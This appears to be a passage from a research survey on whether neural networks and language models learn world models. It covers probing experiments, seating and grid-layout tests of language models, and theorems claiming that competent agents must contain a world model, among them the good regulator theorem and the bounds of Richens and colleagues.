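The force was easiest to read from the tenth of the network's 12 blocks. Fine-tuning changed the later blocks most. The neurons that changed most became less closely related to the planet's speed and distance from the star. For Jupiter, the forces predicted by the fine-tuned network had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

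Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data. Every star in those data had the mass of our sun, whereas the original training covered a wide range of masses. Fine-tuning could reduce its error with shortcuts that worked only for systems with a star of that mass. The linear probe learned from 10,000 examples from the wider range, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from changing the network and how much from the narrower data.

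Symbolic regression on the probe's readings found a 1/r² term, but the formula also included a sine term and did not reproduce Newton's full law. The readings were poor for Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and wrong in scale for Uranus. Internò and colleagues also did not run an intervention to test whether the network uses the force to predict positions.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In the same study, networks trained on a simulated supernova predicted it badly, and a linear probe on their activations estimated the energy with an average error of 140%. After full fine-tuning, the error fell to 18%, presumably because the networks learned the task during fine-tuning.

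### What makes knowledge reusable

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining instead. They trained transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits and then fine-tuned each one on 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine between the predicted and true force directions, where 1 is an exact match. A transformer with ordinary next-token training averaged 0.337 over our solar system's eight planets, each sampled at two time intervals.

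The average rose to 0.544 for a version trained to predict both the planet's motion relative to its star and changes in the network's own activations. Since the fine-tuning was the same, pretraining clearly affected how easily the network learned forces. The higher score is still far from matching Newton's law, and it comes from a single pretraining run.

A network with a good map can still have trouble adding new places to it. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks were never given the cities' coordinates, but one trained on seven kinds of question developed a recognizable map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them, including some of the original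 data to prevent forgetting.

Fine-tuning on angles made the network much better at using the new cities in all the other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. The network started with the same map in both cases, so its failure after learning distances can't mean that the map was absent.

These results weaken the inference from poor fine-tuning to missing knowledge, but the original test is still relevant. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team did not ask whether such networks could ever move from predictions to a world model: "It's just, have they done it so far?" By the team's standard, a network has a world model if it draws on that model when it learns a new task. A physicist with a few force measurements would have gained little by fine-tuning the orbit network on them, even if the force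 could already be read from the network before fine-tuning.

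## General-purpose language models: seating puzzles and places described in text

The taxi, Othello, chess and orbit networks each learned from one kind of sequence. A general-purpose language model learns from text on almost every subject, and a user can describe a small new world to it in a prompt. Researchers can test whether the model forms a consistent picture of a world it has only just read about and can use that picture for a task. Their broad training also makes these models more likely to have the wide competence that the necessity claim assumes.

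### Three people in three seats

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models logic puzzles about three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, in a row of three seats. The model receives statements such as "Ann is in seat 1" or "Ben is two seats away from Cal". Six arrangements are possible at the start. The state is the set of arrangements consistent with every statement so far, and a new statement is valid if it is consistent with at least one of them.

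Different statements can lead to the same state. If Ben is two seats away from Cal, they must have the two end seats, which leaves Ann in the middle. "Ann is in seat 2" leaves the same two arrangements. A coherent model should therefore give the same answers about which further statements could be true, whichever of the two it was given. In both cases, Ben could be in seat 1, but Ann could not be in seat 3.

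The team had to adapt the compression and distinction tests because they had no access to token probabilities, and because letting the models reason in writing before answering made it impractical to sample long continuations. They asked the models whether a further statement was possible. For compression, they took 100 states, prepared two lists of statements leading to each, and tried five further statements after both lists. A model failed if it accepted any of the five after one list and rejected it after the other. For distinction, they used lists leading to different states and measured how often the model recognised a statement that was valid after only one of them. They did not measure distinction precision because it would have taken too many queries.

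The first column of scores shows how often each model solved ordinary puzzles, in which the statements leave only one arrangement.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
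| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The compression scores above come from the paper's table, where the best is 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B. This conflicts with the main text, which puts every model at 40% or below, and with an appendix, which puts them at 35% or below.

GPT-4 solved every ordinary puzzle but answered consistently for only about a fifth of the states. This is stronger evidence of inconsistency than a similar score in the much stricter taxi test, because the puzzle test requires only five answers to match. If a model gives conflicting answers for a share d of the statements, it passes with probability (1 − d)⁵, so GPT-4's score of 0.21 implies that d is about 0.27. If conflicts are more common for some states than for others, the average d must be higher. For Qwen 1.5 110B, the same calculation gives about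 0.12.

Flipping a coin for every answer would score about 0.03 on compression, and about 0.25 on distinction if each statement needed one answer after each list. GPT-3.5 therefore did worse than chance on distinction, although it beat GPT-4 on compression. A model that tends to give the same answer regardless of the text would produce this pattern. As with the half-trained taxi network, a higher compression score doesn't necessarily mean a better world model.

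Vafa and colleagues conclude that language models can solve such puzzles without a coherent world model. However, GPT-4 got its perfect score on an easier task than the one on which it was inconsistent. To solve an ordinary puzzle, the model has to find one arrangement. To reject a further statement, it has to check that none of the remaining arrangements fits, and there may be several. Missing information can't explain the inconsistency, because the prompt contained everything the model needed, and a person could list the six arrangements and cross out the impossible ones.

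### A grid of unrelated words

The seating puzzles give the rules of their world in plain language. In a harder kind of test, the model has to work out a world's layout from examples. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) uses a task of this kind that Core Francisco Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers place common, unrelated words at random on a grid of 16 or 25 squares, then list the words that a random walk passes through, so consecutive words in the text are always neighbours on the grid. They also use lines of 16 or 25 words, for which the text lists random pairs of neighbours.

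Nothing in the model's training can help with the layout, because the words are in arbitrary places. Yet after enough text, the model's activations begin to reflect it. Lepori and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over a window of 50 steps, giving a point hᵢ for word i, and calculated the normalised Dirichlet energy:

E = (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words) / (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of words).

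Suppose four words stand for intersections A to D on the little street. If their points are all equally far apart, the three neighbouring pairs account for three of six equal terms, so E is 0.5. If the points lie in order at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the neighbouring pairs contribute 3 out of a total of 20, so E is 0.15. A second measure, distance correlation, compares the distance between each pair of points with the number of steps between their words.

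The team tested four models whose activations they could examine: three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 13B. The activations generally matched the layout better as the text grew longer, although in some cases the match later got worse.

### Predicting the next word

In their first experiment, Lepori and colleagues asked for the next word of the walk in two ways. In one, the walk was part of the model's own unfinished response, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Any neighbour of the walk's last word counted as correct.

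Across 1,000 random placements of the words for each model and layout, the models usually named a neighbour when continuing their own response, but did poorly when the walk was in the user's message. The activations reflected the layout about equally well in both cases, and if anything slightly better in the second. Extending the walk to 1,500 steps did not help. Lepori and colleagues describe the layout information as largely inert, meaning that the activations contain it but the model does not use it for the task.

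They infer this from the models' mistakes but did not check it by editing the activations. The models may also never have had a map. To continue a walk, a model only has to retrieve the words that followed the current word earlier in the text. This is easiest when the current word is the last token, which might explain why the formatting tokens did so much harm. The layout in the activations could be a side effect of the network mixing some of the previous word into the current one. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours, so this mixing would draw neighbours together on average.

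### Rules that need the whole layout

The second experiment is more informative because a model can't solve most of it just by remembering pairs of words. After the walk, the model sees examples of a rule that links each word to one elsewhere on the layout, such as the word two squares below it, and then has to apply the rule to a new word. Lepori and colleagues call this task adaptive world modelling. They used one-step and two-step rules and, on the larger grid, a rule that goes two squares in one direction and one in the other.

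All four models did badly. Their best results, about 40%, were on the 16-word grid with the one-step and two-step rules. Even these are weak evidence of a map, because simple strategies do almost as well.

For the one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the new word, so the model can pick one of the neighbours it has seen. Lepori and colleagues calculated how often this strategy would succeed.

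| Layout | Success from guessing a neighbour |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 | 52.1% |
| Grid of 16 | 33.3% |
| Grid of 25 | 31.2% |

On the line of 16, for example, 15 words have a next word. The first has one neighbour and the other 14 have two, so picking a neighbour at random gives the next word (1 + 14 × ½)/15 = 53.3% of the time.

For the two-step rule on the 16-word grid, a model could narrow down the answer by elimination. Only eight words have another word two squares below them, which makes eight pairs, and the prompt gives six of these as examples. The examples use up 12 words and the question uses another, which leaves three, one of which is the answer. A model that guesses among these three would be right a third of the time without any knowledge of the grid.

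A model with a perfect map might still fail because it can't work out the rule. To check this, the team gave the models the coordinates of every word. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid with the one-step and two-step rules. Difficulty with the rule therefore explains only part of the failure. The activations for the same words also reflected the layout less well in the examples than in the walk, so the models had partly lost whatever they had learned about the layout by the time they needed it.

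Performance remained poor even when Lepori and colleagues first showed the models three rounds of the task with the same layout and rule, to address the possibility that the examples' relevance to the walk was unclear. Longer walks did not help Gemma 3 27B either.

### Models that reason in writing

Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each received 1,500 steps of a walk or 1,500 pairs of neighbours. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, while the GPT-5 models set their own limit.

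Many of these results were much better than those of the four open models, especially on lines with the one-step and two-step rules. Accuracy fell sharply on grids, even though the text was long enough to determine the layout. A 16-word grid has 24 pairs of neighbours, or 48 possible steps, and a 1,500-step walk takes each step about 31 times on average. On grids, most of the models were still good at naming a neighbour of the last word.

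The difference between lines and grids may arise because a list of neighbours doesn't include directions. The model can order a line without them by starting at a word with only one neighbour and following the chain. On a grid, it has to work out which word is below which by fitting all the words together, whereas the taxi data labelled every move with a compass direction. A model can therefore get every individual step right and still lack the map that the rule requires.

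Two further tests support this explanation. When Lepori and colleagues gave the two Gemini models the layout explicitly, both applied the rules almost perfectly. When asked to describe the structure behind 1,000 walks, the models usually recognised the grid, although a response counted as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even with the words in the wrong places. When told the size of the grid and that the rule concerned positions, the models did better on the original task but still made mistakes.

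Reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it worse at both tasks. Turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made it much better, particularly at predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal representations instead of a possibly faulty written account.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. The results therefore do not show that current models would fail, and the seating scores from 2024 are even weaker evidence about them.

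### Writing the state down

Written reasoning changes what a coherent world model requires. A network that answers immediately has to compute the state from the whole history of moves in its activations, within a fixed number of layers, but a model that reasons in writing can record the state after every move and read it before the next. On the four-intersection street, it could write "Start at A. East to B. East to C. West to B." Each step then needs only one entry from the transition table.

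A probe could then miss the state entirely. If the model reads a list of moves and works out the taxi's position only when it starts writing, its activations at the end of the list may not encode the position. Once the model has written "the taxi is at C", the position is in the text, and success depends on making each update correctly. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step gets through 100 steps without error 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Long problems can therefore defeat a model that has learned every transition but occasionally copies or applies one wrongly, much as the taxi network had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position.

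Output tests also become harder to run, because a model may write many different chains of reasoning before the same answer. An exact compression score would have to average over all of them, so the seating test relied on direct questions. Those questions measure what matters to a user, who depends on the network and its written reasoning together. The theorem of Richens and colleagues similarly concerns an agent's choices, and a state that the agent writes down and uses is part of how it makes them.

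A model that writes a correct map may not have used it, since a model's account of its own working can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was for addition. Editing the text could help to settle this, and would be much simpler than editing activations. A researcher could change "the taxi is at C" to "the taxi is at B" and check whether the following moves are legal from B. If the model continued as though the taxi were still at C, it would be relying on the original list of moves or on its activations, and the written state would have no effect on its moves, like a probe direction that the model doesn't use.

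## Theorems that competent agents must contain a world model

Proving that competent agents must contain a world model requires a theorem that covers every system that performs well enough, whatever its architecture or training, because an experiment can look for a world model only in the network it examines. Researchers have tried to prove such a theorem since 1970, but the earliest attempt proved a much weaker result than the one stated in its title.

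### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to show that regulating a system requires modeling it. If they were right, a brain must model its surroundings to keep an organism alive.

In their setup, a system is in state s with a fixed probability, a regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. They call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcomes,

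H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as possible, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible. Their theorem states that the simplest successful regulator is a function h from states to responses.

To prove this, suppose the regulator sometimes gives one response in a certain state and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by more often giving the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

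This shows only that a regulator has no need to randomize. Conant and Ashby call h a model of the system, but it is just a deterministic policy. Richens and colleagues object that h could even be constant, giving the same response in every state. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. A reader's comment on Wentworth's 2021 post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with garbage, and it counts as optimal because the outcome is always the same.

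Wentworth's repaired version adds a variety of tasks. The regulator receives some information about the system, stores some or all of it, and later receives a second input that in effect selects the task. If every difference in what the first input reveals about the system would change the best action in at least one task, an optimal regulator must store everything that input reveals about the system. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves instead that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs. This result is about possible interpretations, so it does not show that the regulator has learned anything.

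### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes it, under suitable conditions a controller can achieve perfect regulation for a class of signals only if it contains a dynamical copy of whatever generates those signals.

The principle would be false if it did not require robustness. Suppose a controller has to hold a machine's output g·u at a target r, where u is the input and g is the machine's gain. Setting u to r/g hits the target exactly with no internal model. If r is 10 and g is 2, the input is 5. But if the gain rises by 10%, to 2.2, the same input produces an output of 11, which is 10% above the target.

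Integral control keeps adjusting the input for as long as there is an error. One such rule is

new u = u + 0.2 · (r − g·u).

After the gain rises, the error shrinks from 1 to 0.56, then 0.31, then 0.18, and is below 0.01 after eight steps. The input stops changing only when g·u equals r, so the controller reaches the target without using the value of the new gain.

The internal model here is simple. A constant target keeps its value from one moment to the next, and so does the controller's input once the error is zero. To follow an oscillating target, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency. In both cases, the controller models the signal it has to follow, not the machine it controls.

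### Robust agents and causal models

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. The changes are local interventions, which alter one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. The theorem also uses mixtures of interventions, in which one is selected at random.

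The proof relies on finding the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lawn is wet, and a running sprinkler wets it with probability 0.8. The agent can't see the lawn or the sprinkler, but it knows that someone will turn the sprinkler on with probability q and will otherwise cover the lawn to keep it dry. The lawn is then wet with probability 0.8q, so the best guess changes from "dry" to "wet" when q passes 0.625. An observer who sees the guess change at that point can calculate the probability that a running sprinkler wets the lawn as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar test with the sprinkler off would show whether the sprinkler affects the lawn or merely tends to run when the lawn is wet.

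For an optimal agent, this method recovers the exact causal model of every variable that affects its success, except in finely balanced environments. If the agent has small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to that regret, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret under such changes.

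The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. It therefore covers prediction and classification, but not driving a taxi, where each turn changes the taxi's location.

### Goals with many steps

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that act on their environment. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can reach every state from every other state through some sequence of actions, and it always sees the current state.

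The four-intersection street fits this description if impossible moves leave the taxi where it is. To make the transitions uncertain, suppose snow lies between B and C, so that going East from B gets the taxi to C with probability P and otherwise leaves it at B.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of such sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. "Reach C, then return to A" has depth 2. A composite goal offers a choice between several sequences, and its depth is that of the longest. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine in many steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to judge which option is more likely to work.

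The agent is a policy that takes the history and the goal and returns one action. It has failure rate δ if, for every composite goal of depth n or less,

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) · best possible chance of success.

If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem states that the policy of any such agent, with n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

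|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. For n = 201, it is √(0.5/180), or about 0.053. The table gives the bound for P = 0.5 at three failure rates.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| 201 | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.158 |
| 1,801 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.053 |

The last column shows that even a poor agent can contain an accurate model. If an agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but maintains this for goals with up to 1,801 steps, its policy still determines P to within about 0.05. For nearly optimal agents, the error shrinks faster than the table suggests, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

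Rare transitions are harder to recover. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the bound is about 0.0105, so the estimated probability could be zero. The bound is zero for transitions that always or never happen, so in a deterministic world such as a street map or a board game, any agent that meets the theorem's condition must encode every transition exactly. Whether the networks in the earlier sections meet that condition is a separate question.

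### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. To find P on the snowy street, an experimenter gives the taxi this goal: "Go to B and try East ten times, returning to B after each attempt. Either start with the action East and reach C at most k times, or start with the action West and reach C more than k times." The agent's first action commits it to one side of the bet.

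The taxi has no time limit and can always return to B, so success depends only on how the ten attempts turn out. The number of successful attempts follows a binomial distribution. For P = 0.5, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.828 | West |
| 4 | 0.377 | 0.623 | West |
| 5 | 0.623 | 0.377 | East |
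| 6 | 0.828 | 0.172 | East |

An optimal agent changes its first action at k = 5, and dividing 5 by the ten attempts gives the correct estimate of 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.1 must change at the same point. It may choose the worse side only if that side is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one, and 0.377 is about 61% of 0.623. An agent with δ = 0.5 could choose wrongly at k = 4 or k = 5, so it might change anywhere from k = 4 to k = 6 and give an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6.

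The experimenter needs only the first action for each value of k, and the taxi never has to make the trips. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt consists of two sub-goals and the opening action adds one more. The same method recovers every other transition.

One objection is that these goals are little more than questions about P, so it is unsurprising that an agent which answers them well must have P encoded in its policy. Few users would ask a taxi to go East at most five times out of ten. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but leave identifying them to later research. The theorem as proved requires competence at these unusual goals, which an agent could lack while performing very well at everything its users want.

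### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is uninformative at a depth of 1, and a second theorem shows that no proof could give a useful one. This theorem concerns myopic agents, which pursue only goals that the next state can satisfy. Even if such an agent is optimal for all these goals, its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

The argument uses a world in which actions make no difference. If every action leads to C with the same probability, every choice is optimal for reaching C, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. No set of choices can rule out such a world, so the choices can't reveal the probability. A myopic agent's policy can still contain some information, such as that East is at least as likely as West to lead to C, but it need not include the probability for either action.

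### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method on random environments with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from each agent's choices among goals of various depths, using a simpler version of the procedure above. The table gives the average error.

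| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, whatever the depth, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered the environment fairly well because the agents' average regret was low. This matters in practice because a real system is much more likely to do well on average than to do well at every goal.

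The errors stop falling at depths of about 200, probably because the agents' own knowledge is no more accurate than that. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps include each about 100 times. If each action had five equally likely outcomes, estimating their probabilities from 100 trials would give an average error of about 0.032, close to the 0.031 in the table.

These agents also learned an explicit model of the environment from their training steps and used it to plan. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, not this model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from agents known to have one. It doesn't test the more surprising implication that an agent trained without an explicit model would have to acquire one.

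### Randomized policies and partial observation

The 2025 theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the whole state. Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that may choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. This type of proof needs that limit because flipping a coin between the two sides of a bet always gives at least half the best possible chance of success. An agent with δ = 1/2 could do this for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing.

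Randomization also weakens the guarantee. For m attempts at a transition, the bound becomes

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts (a depth of 201), this is about 0.079, compared with 0.053 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also proves that the original bets, which combine a very large number of possible sequences, can be replaced by a choice between two, such as "reach C r times in a row" and "fail to reach C ten times in a row". If P is 0.3, ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. Two successes in a row have a probability of 0.09 and three have 0.027, so an optimal agent switches from the first goal to the second between r = 2 and r = 3. This switch places P between about 0.245 and 0.302. As the depth n grows, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n.

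The theorem also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. This result is weaker than it sounds because, with no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so it needs knowledge only for its first action. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without ever knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

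### Good performance on average

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the failure rate for every goal with the average regret over a set of bets, which is closer to the 20-state experiment. Suppose one side of a bet would succeed 80% of the time and the other 20%. If the agent puts a probability w on the wrong side, its chance of success is 0.8 − 0.6w, and its regret relative to the best choice is 0.75w. An average regret of 0.1 on such bets means w averages about 0.13. Bets close to 50–50 give little information about w, because choosing the wrong side barely lowers the chance of success.

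Adding up these limits over all the bets gives a bound on the average error of the recovered model:

average error ≤ t/√m + δ̄/c + a term that shrinks as 1/m.

Here δ̄ is the average regret and m is again the number of attempts. The numbers t and c depend on how far from 50–50 a bet has to be for the proof to use it. If the proof uses only bets whose better side succeeds at least 75% of the time, t is about 1.73 and c is about 0.67. The second term does not shrink as the goals get longer, and c is always less than 1, so the error bound never falls below the average regret. In the worst-case theorem, longer goals do reduce the error towards zero, for any δ below 1. An agent that is only good on average can be consistently wrong about a few transitions.

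Nayebi also handles partial observation, using goals that don't refer to hidden states. The agent instead bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose a driver on the original street, without snow, sees only which exits an intersection has, so B and C look the same. The driver must bet on whether one more move East will lead to a dead end. The answer is no after the history "East" and yes after "East, East". If the driver's memory is the same after both histories, the driver makes the same bet, and the average regret over the two is one half. Low regret therefore requires memory that distinguishes histories whenever they call for opposite, confident bets.

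This condition resembles the distinction test for the taxi networks. However, the theorem allows the agent to store different memories after two histories that reach the same state, as long as its confident bets agree. Nayebi proves that the agent must store the same memory after both histories only by further assuming that its memory makes no unnecessary distinctions.

Simple bets do not reveal the exact probability an agent assigns to an event. An agent that thinks an event 60% likely and one that thinks it 90% likely will both bet that it happens. To recover the probability, the experimenter has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds until the choice changes. Even a perfect transition function does not generally determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted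 differently. Nayebi concludes that what an agent must represent depends on its tasks, because no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

### What an agent must remember

An agent that moves between several environments may have to work out which one it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proved that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory in that state must differ between the two environments, at least on average. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret is small compared with the loss from choosing the wrong action there, and that every nearly optimal agent has a good chance of reaching that state.

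Yamin and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent's goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent knows its goal but not whether the controls are swapped, so it has to try a control and remember the result. The table shows the results for agents trained eight times each.

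| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit to fork | Probe accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Last three steps | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent, sees states | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 78% | 48% | 100% |

The probe's task was to predict from the agent's activations whether the controls were swapped. No agent could have known this on its first visit to the fork. After trying one arm and coming back, the agents with memory almost always encoded the answer. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always committing to one arm, apparently because contradictory training signals made it wander around the fork.

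By a second theorem, a decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory if the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a suitable set of one-step goals. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on the memory of the recurrent agent that saw only states mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. This theorem gives weaker support for the necessity claim because it assumes that the memory contains this information instead of deriving that from good performance.

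### What "contain" means

When Richens and colleagues write that an agent "contains" a world model, they mean that its policy determines one. The same procedure works in every environment, turning the policy of any agent that meets the condition into estimates of the transition probabilities. The procedure has no training data, so the information can only come from the policy. Probes are trained, and a common worry is that they might learn part of the answer themselves. A neural network computes its policy from its activations, so the information must also be somewhere in the network.

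The theorem does not show where the information is or what form it takes. Suppose an engineer used an accurate map to find the best action for every goal and history, then stored only the answers in a table. An agent that looked up its actions in the table would never plan, and no part of the table would look like a map. The procedure would still recover the transition probabilities, so the agent would contain a world model in the theorem's sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, by contrast, saw no point in crediting a stored table of tic-tac-toe moves with a model of the game.

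Such a table would be impractical because, as Cifuentes calculates, the number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A real agent with low regret on so many goals would need a compact way to generate its answers, and a model that it uses for planning is a natural candidate. This is a plausibility argument and is not part of the proof.

The recovered model describes the real environment, which may differ from the agent's own model of it. If the agent is instead nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong. The transition function also contains less information than the causal model in the 2024 theorem. If two features of the state change in the same step, the transition probabilities generally don't show whether one caused the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires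 strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Competence implies a world model, but the converse does not hold. An agent could have an accurate model and plan badly with it, in which case its regret would be high and the theorem would not apply. The recovery procedure might then miss knowledge that a probe could find.

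## Whether the experiments contradict the theorems

No experiment can refute the theorems unless one of the proofs contains a mistake. Experiments could still undermine the necessity claim as people usually understand it, if researchers found a system that is good at a wide range of ordinary tasks and contains no model of its environment. None of the systems in the earlier sections is clearly an example, mainly because nobody tested them for the kind of competence the theorems assume.

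### What a counterexample would need

A counterexample to the 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues would be an agent whose failure rate stays below 1 on every composite goal up to some depth, but whose choices give transition probabilities outside the theorem's error bound. Nobody could observe such an agent, because the recovery procedure uses the agent's first action in each bet, and those same actions limit how well the agent can do on the bets. An agent that bets well therefore gives accurate estimates.

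The informal claim is easier to test because competence and the world model can be measured separately. A researcher could measure how often a system achieves varied everyday goals, such as driving to one place and then another while avoiding a third, and then use probes and interventions to look for the transitions. Finding a high success rate but no transitions would count against the claim. The table compares the main cases with these requirements.

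| System | Does it act? | Goals it receives | Tasks tested | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | Chooses turns | One destination | Ordinary trips, random trips, detours | No valid routes at a detour rate of 50% |
| Taxi, random walks | Chooses turns | One destination | Ordinary trips, random trips, detours | 51% of routes valid at an adversarial detour rate of 75% |
| Othello, synthetic games | Chooses moves | None | Legal play, with some moves replaced | 96% of games legal |
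| Othello, championship games | Chooses moves | None | Legal play, with some moves replaced | Almost no games legal |
| Chess, 24 networks | Chooses Black's moves | None | Legal play against five kinds of opponent | Errors in up to 100% of games |
| Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | Gives an answer | One calculation | Four operations on numbers up to 300 | 84% correct on multiplication |
| Orbit network | No | None | Predicting positions, then forces after fine-tuning | No recognisable force law |
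| GPT-4, seating puzzles | Answers questions | One question at a time | Solving puzzles, judging further statements | Consistent answers for 21% of states |
| Four open models, word layouts | Answer questions | One rule to apply | Naming a neighbour, applying a rule | At most about 40% correct on the rules |

The orbit network has no actions, so the theorem does not apply to it. The game networks choose moves, but they are not given goals. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* gives Othello-GPT's error rate in predicting legal moves as 0.01%, compared with 93.29% before training. This rate does not measure whether the network could bring about a particular position.

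Language models are the only systems in the table that could be given the theorem's goals, because a user can write any goal into a prompt. For example, a researcher could describe a small town and offer a model the bets in words. The seating and word-layout experiments used narrower tasks.

### The taxi model's goals

To apply the theorem to the taxi, we can treat intersections as states, directions as actions and the destination as the goal. We would also have to change the rules so that an illegal turn leaves the taxi where it is. In Vafa and colleagues' setup, an illegal turn leads to a reject state that no move leads out of, but the theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees its current state at every step and has no time limit, whereas the network has to infer its position and has at most 100 moves.

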